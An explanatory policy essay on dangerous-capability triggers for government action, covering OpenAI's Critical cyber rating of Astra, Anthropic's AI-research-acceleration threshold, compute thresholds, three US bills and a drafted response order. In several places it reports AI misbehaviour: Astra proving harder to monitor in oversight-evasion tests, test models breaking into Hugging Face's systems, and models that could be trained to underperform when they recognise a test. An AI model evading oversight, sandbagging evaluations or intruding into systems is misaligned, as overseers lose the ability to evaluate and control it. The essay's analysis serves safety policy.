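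The United States has overestimated a rival in this way before. In the late 1950s, politicians and defence officials warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the fear helped justify a large arms build-up. Better intelligence later showed that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

### How an alarm could be missed

Suppose a rival tries to stay hidden by building ten sites, each with the computing power of 5,000 H100s, half the size that *How to Catch a GPU* considers mostly detectable. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, one site could repeat Qwen3-Max's training run in about three months. Grok 4's run would take one site nearly eight years, but all ten could do it in under ten months if they worked together without losing efficiency. Real sites would lose some efficiency, although researchers are getting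 better at training across multiple sites.

A ministry could fail to recognise AGI in a rival country's programme. The rival's laboratory might publish only models weaker than its best, and foreign testers would correctly report that none of them is AGI. Translators, wary after an earlier false alarm, might write "general-purpose AI" every time, even in the one document that means AGI. If the ministry also saw no sudden hiring and no large new building, its order to respond to AGI would never take effect.

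The harm from a missed event depends on what the ministry was waiting to do. Suppose it planned to secure networks only after an alarm, and required four signs before raising one to avoid false alarms. By the earlier figures, it would miss 59% of true events. If the chance of AGI is 10% each year, the chance that the rival reaches AGI unnoticed is 5.9% a year. If attacks on unprepared networks would then cause 500 units of damage, the expected loss is about 30 units a year. Security work that cost 10 units a year and prevented those losses would be worth doing whether or not anyone saw a sign.

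## Thresholds for specific capabilities instead of AGI

A ministry that can't tell whether a rival has AGI could instead watch for the ability it fears most. A capability threshold sets the level of one dangerous ability, such as attacking computer networks, at which particular safeguards are called for. Leading AI companies already use such thresholds to decide how to protect and release their models. In 2026, OpenAI gave a model its highest cybersecurity rating for the first time, and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

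### How OpenAI's "Critical" level works

A capability threshold needs a threat, a level of ability, a test for that level and a required response. OpenAI set out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical", and the threat behind it is severe harm from cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

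- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks that use them
- plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal

This is much narrower than any definition of AGI. Assessors don't have to decide whether the model can design earbuds or remember last week's conversation. But "many", "well-protected" and "novel" are still open to interpretation. If a model could break into 5 of 20 well-protected systems, two honest assessors might rate it differently.

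The test is the least definite part. OpenAI combines benchmarks with expert assessments and has announced no pass mark, so its own staff judge the evidence as a whole. The response is more definite, because OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse and against harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. The model could take such actions as soon as the company starts using it internally, so the response has to begin before release.

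### How Astra came to be rated Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It immediately paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A pause does far less harm than a serious cyberattack, so it made sense to act on incomplete evidence.

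On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first at this level. The evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but that benchmark uses publicly known flaws, so Astra might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

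OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, only partly because of the rating. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI's president made his AGI claim the same day, but this restriction did not depend on it.

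The safeguards were better than before but far from complete. On tests using requests designed to trick a model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of getting past those refusals at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the extra filters and monitoring that OpenAI puts around the model. Fried reported that Astra was also harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which OpenAI called a serious decline.

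### What outside testers found

Outside results matter because OpenAI graded its own model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones on real software and hardware. Astra solved none in the top category, "Elite". The Critical rating could still be right, because a flaw's severity is different from the difficulty of finding it, and a model can be very dangerous without solving the hardest challenges. Astra also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels don't seem to match what is difficult for AI.

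Stronger support came on 1 December from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on AISI's hardest simulated company network so far, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above about 78%, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05.

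*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI judged that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore show what someone could do with a model without safeguards against an undefended network.

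This confirmation came three months after OpenAI rated Astra. A ministry that required independent evidence before acting would have waited until Astra's successor was already on sale.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is the hardest ability to set a threshold for, because the danger lies in how fast AI improves. A company whose AI speeds up its research might reach every other threshold sooner, leaving governments less time to prepare. To detect this, someone has to measure how fast research is progressing inside the company and work out how much of any change is due to AI.

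Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of this kind. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which Anthropic may "observe or expect". AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

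If models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of ability, they would now have to gain 20 to meet the threshold. They would not meet it if the extra 10 points came entirely from buying more chips, because the policy concerns the automation of research.

METR spent 11 weeks looking for such a change at Anthropic, studying internal test results, surveys, and data on computing and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

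METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. That is enough under Anthropic's policy, which requires only a substantial contribution, but not under a rule that required AI to cause the whole doubling.

Outsiders can't fully check these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

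The threshold is also much more exact than the measurements, as it was for the inspectors at Cochran's plutonium plant. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted version implied 1.97. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide a range to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

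Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment. She estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so doubling the pace of progress without extra computing power would require methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

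The agreement between those two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's comes from a very simple model and the other from people's impressions of their own work. A discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR suggests that engineers might test many more ideas in code without finding good ones any more often. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would only double the overall pace.

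In its February 2026 report, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the sample was so small.

### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on the performance of its existing models. In a safety document published a day earlier, it had said, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety document covered a single model, while the statement to investors concerned the direction of the company's research.

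Acting when faster progress is expected gives more warning than waiting for a benchmark to reveal it, because by then researchers have already done the work that caused it. Anthropic had admitted this weakness eight days earlier, when it added to the same filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner also points out that Anthropic kept forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment. The promise in OpenAI's charter to help a rival with a "better-than-even chance" of success had a similar weakness, because it also depended on a forecast.

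The determination's practical effect is also unclear. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and improve security. After meeting the threshold, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". It had separately recommended stricter measures for the whole industry, but declined to commit to following them alone. A ministry that copies the forecast should therefore decide how to respond before the forecast comes true.

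The method would be very hard to use on a foreign laboratory. Even with the company's cooperation, METR produced a wide range. Published models would reveal less. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that one model was a sudden jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's internal models.

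### Compute thresholds

Some laws use a compute threshold instead of measuring ability. Their rules apply when the calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), exceeds a stated amount. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

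Developers can estimate the total before training starts. A common rule is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of pieces of text it will learn from, then by six. For a model with 200 billion values and 10 trillion pieces of text, this gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just above the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

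Outsiders can make a rougher estimate from the size of a data centre. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per chip per second, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 290 days to reach 10²⁶. A ministry could work out which sites can cross a threshold within a given period, even if it can't see what they are training.

However, the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps changing. If better methods reduce it to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. The three-year figure is below both thresholds, so the law would look as strict as before but would no longer cover new models with the same dangerous ability.

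A model can also become more capable after training. An AI agent may get further when it is allowed to process more text, so AISI's charts for an earlier simulated network plot each model's progress against that allowance. Better surrounding software can raise a model's scores without further training, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which transfers some of the large model's ability at much lower cost.

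Compute thresholds are therefore better for choosing which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting developers argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and by letting the Commission designate a model below it as posing such a risk.

### The five tests applied to capabilities

| Test | OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Doubling of AI progress | 10²⁵ FLOP |
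|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Yes, for testers who have the model with its safeguards off | Only with a company's internal data, and then roughly | Developers can count it; outsiders can estimate it |
| Agreed | Mostly, apart from words such as "many" | No; people dispute the baseline and AI's share | Yes |
| Timely | Four weeks from first warning to release | Earlier if forecasts count | Yes; known before training |
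| Tied to the danger | Closely, but only to cyberattack | Indirectly, by bringing other dangers closer | Loosely, and less so each year |
| Hard to game | No; OpenAI chooses the tests and grades the result | No; the company controls the data and forecasts | Partly; a developer can stay below it or use other methods |

The Critical level is tied more closely to danger than AGI is, and easier to observe. It shares most of AGI's other problems.

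Companies usually decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold, and the decision affects their business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AI-driven research as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company told investors it needs this research to keep up with rivals. Concluding that the research had become too dangerous to continue would therefore be expensive for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. In both cases, the written threshold would matter less than the judgement of the people running the company.

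Companies also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework, although Representative Harrigan's amendment treats it as one of the abilities that make AI dangerous. Anthropic's policy, in the version the company applied in November, had been in force only since July. A ministry that refers to a company's threshold should copy the wording, as it should with OpenAI's definition of AGI.

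Tests also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building its hardest network, and the first models to solve it did so the first time AISI tested them. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on security, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had also stopped being informative. A required response can fail even when the threshold works. According to the same post, a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap for 11 months before Anthropic noticed.

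Khlaaf and West object to starting from what AI can do. In older safety work, Starr and others began with the harm a society would accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. OpenAI's Critical level contains no comparable figure, so a minister can't use it to judge how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, or whether the public would accept that risk.

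The remaining objection to capability thresholds is that a list of dangerous abilities, like a list of scenarios, can miss an unexpected danger. A system that is good but not exceptional at hacking, persuasion, planning and managing people might stay below every threshold and still be able to run a long sabotage campaign by combining these abilities. A test of generality, such as an AGI threshold, might detect it.

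Defenders of capability thresholds can reasonably answer several of these points. Outsiders can check a company's grade, as AISI did for Astra and METR did for Anthropic. When a test stops being useful, a developer can replace it and keep the threshold, as OpenAI did when it built a new set of browser flaws. A company can also act before it is certain. OpenAI argues that writing down thresholds early lets it plan its response, and points out that it took the same approach in 2025 when its models came close to a lower threshold for biology.

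The danger from a system's generality is harder to address. Drafters can add tests of long, mixed tasks, and a threshold for the ability to do AI research may give early warning of several dangers. A ministry would still need a broad planning assumption and regular wargames to cover the remaining dangers.

### Three bills before Congress

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI that would let the government act on danger without first finding that a system is AGI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what would trigger government action.

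| Proposal | What would lead to government action | Main weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A judgement that a model is dangerous | No binding federal safety standards to judge it against |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer's wish to release an advanced model, which would need approval first | A model kept for internal use might never need approval |
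| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Findings by government evaluators inside AI companies; the government could also require limits on how fast abilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

MONITOR has the clearest trigger, because a company knows when it wants to release a model. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule based on release would not have applied to them. Evaluators inside the company would have a better chance of noticing such a problem early. The SAFE AI draft is also the only one of the three to address the speed of progress directly, though METR's experience suggests that evaluators would struggle to prove that a particular limit had been passed.

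All three rely on American authority over American companies. They could produce tests and trained evaluators that a defence ministry might use, but they would not give anyone access to a foreign laboratory.

### A trigger written out in full

The ministry can now replace "when a rival achieves AGI" with a more specific trigger, but it should first ask which measures need a trigger at all. Astra's results already justify better everyday network security, so that work can start immediately on a planning assumption. Some emergency measures, such as cutting off remote access, are too disruptive to maintain for years. The ministry could reserve those for when anyone can download a model with comparable skill, because a developer can't withdraw such a model or monitor its users.

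An order for that purpose might read:

1. *Action.* The national cyber agency shall order defence networks and designated power, water and telephone companies to close non-essential remote access, install urgent security updates within 72 hours, and monitor their networks around the clock. These measures last for 60 days.
2. *Level.* The agency shall do so when a model whose weights the public can download takes full control of Reference Network 1 in at least 6 of 10 runs, and again in at least 6 of 10 further runs.
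3. *Test.* The agency's testing unit shall test every downloadable model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and any other that it suspects could pass. It shall remove the model's safeguards, give it no human help, and allow up to $1,000 and 72 hours for each run. It shall keep the network's design secret.
4. *Decider.* The head of the testing unit shall certify the result within 10 days of the model's publication, and the agency's director shall issue the order the same day. Neither may hold shares in an AI company or direct cyberattacks.
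5. *No decision.* If the unit misses its deadline, the measures shall begin automatically and last until it reports, for no more than 14 days.
6. *Expiry.* This order expires on 30 June 2027. The minister may renew it only with a new reference network.

The second set of runs reduces false alarms. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 5% chance of reaching 6 out of 10 by luck. If the unit tested 20 such models once each, the chance that at least one would pass is about 62%. Requiring each to pass twice cuts this to about 4%. A model with a true success rate of 80% would still pass both sets 94% of the time.

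The order expires early because AI's cyber abilities are improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would handle tasks nearly three times as long after seven months, and Reference Network 1 might no longer distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones.

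The order does well on most of the five tests because the agency can run a downloadable model itself, officials can agree on a count of successes, and the ability is closely tied to the action. The order could still fail in several ways.

The reference network may be a poor substitute for real ones. If it lacks active defenders, as AISI's networks do, a model might pass the test but fail against a well-staffed power company, causing a damaging false alarm. A water company with old equipment might be much easier to break into, so attackers could succeed there with a model that fails the test. A setup error could also make the reference network easier to break into than the agency intended.

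The budget could be wrong, because a criminal gang may spend only a few dollars on each target, while a hostile state could spend millions on one. Ten days may also be too long, because attackers can start using a model on the day its developer publishes it. A developer could also train a model to perform badly when it recognises a test, or publish one that passes only after somebody else trains it further.

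The order's expiry date creates another gap. AISI found in 2025 that downloadable models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months on its cyber tests, and that lag has since shortened. If the old range applied to GPT-6 Astra, a comparable downloadable model would appear between March and July 2027. If a minister forgot to renew the order in June, it might not be in force when that model appeared. AISI warns that the earlier lag doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

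The largest gap concerns the rival country in the ministry's original plan. If its intelligence service develops a model as capable as Astra and keeps it secret, nobody will be able to download the model, so the condition will not be met even while the service is using it to attack the power grid.
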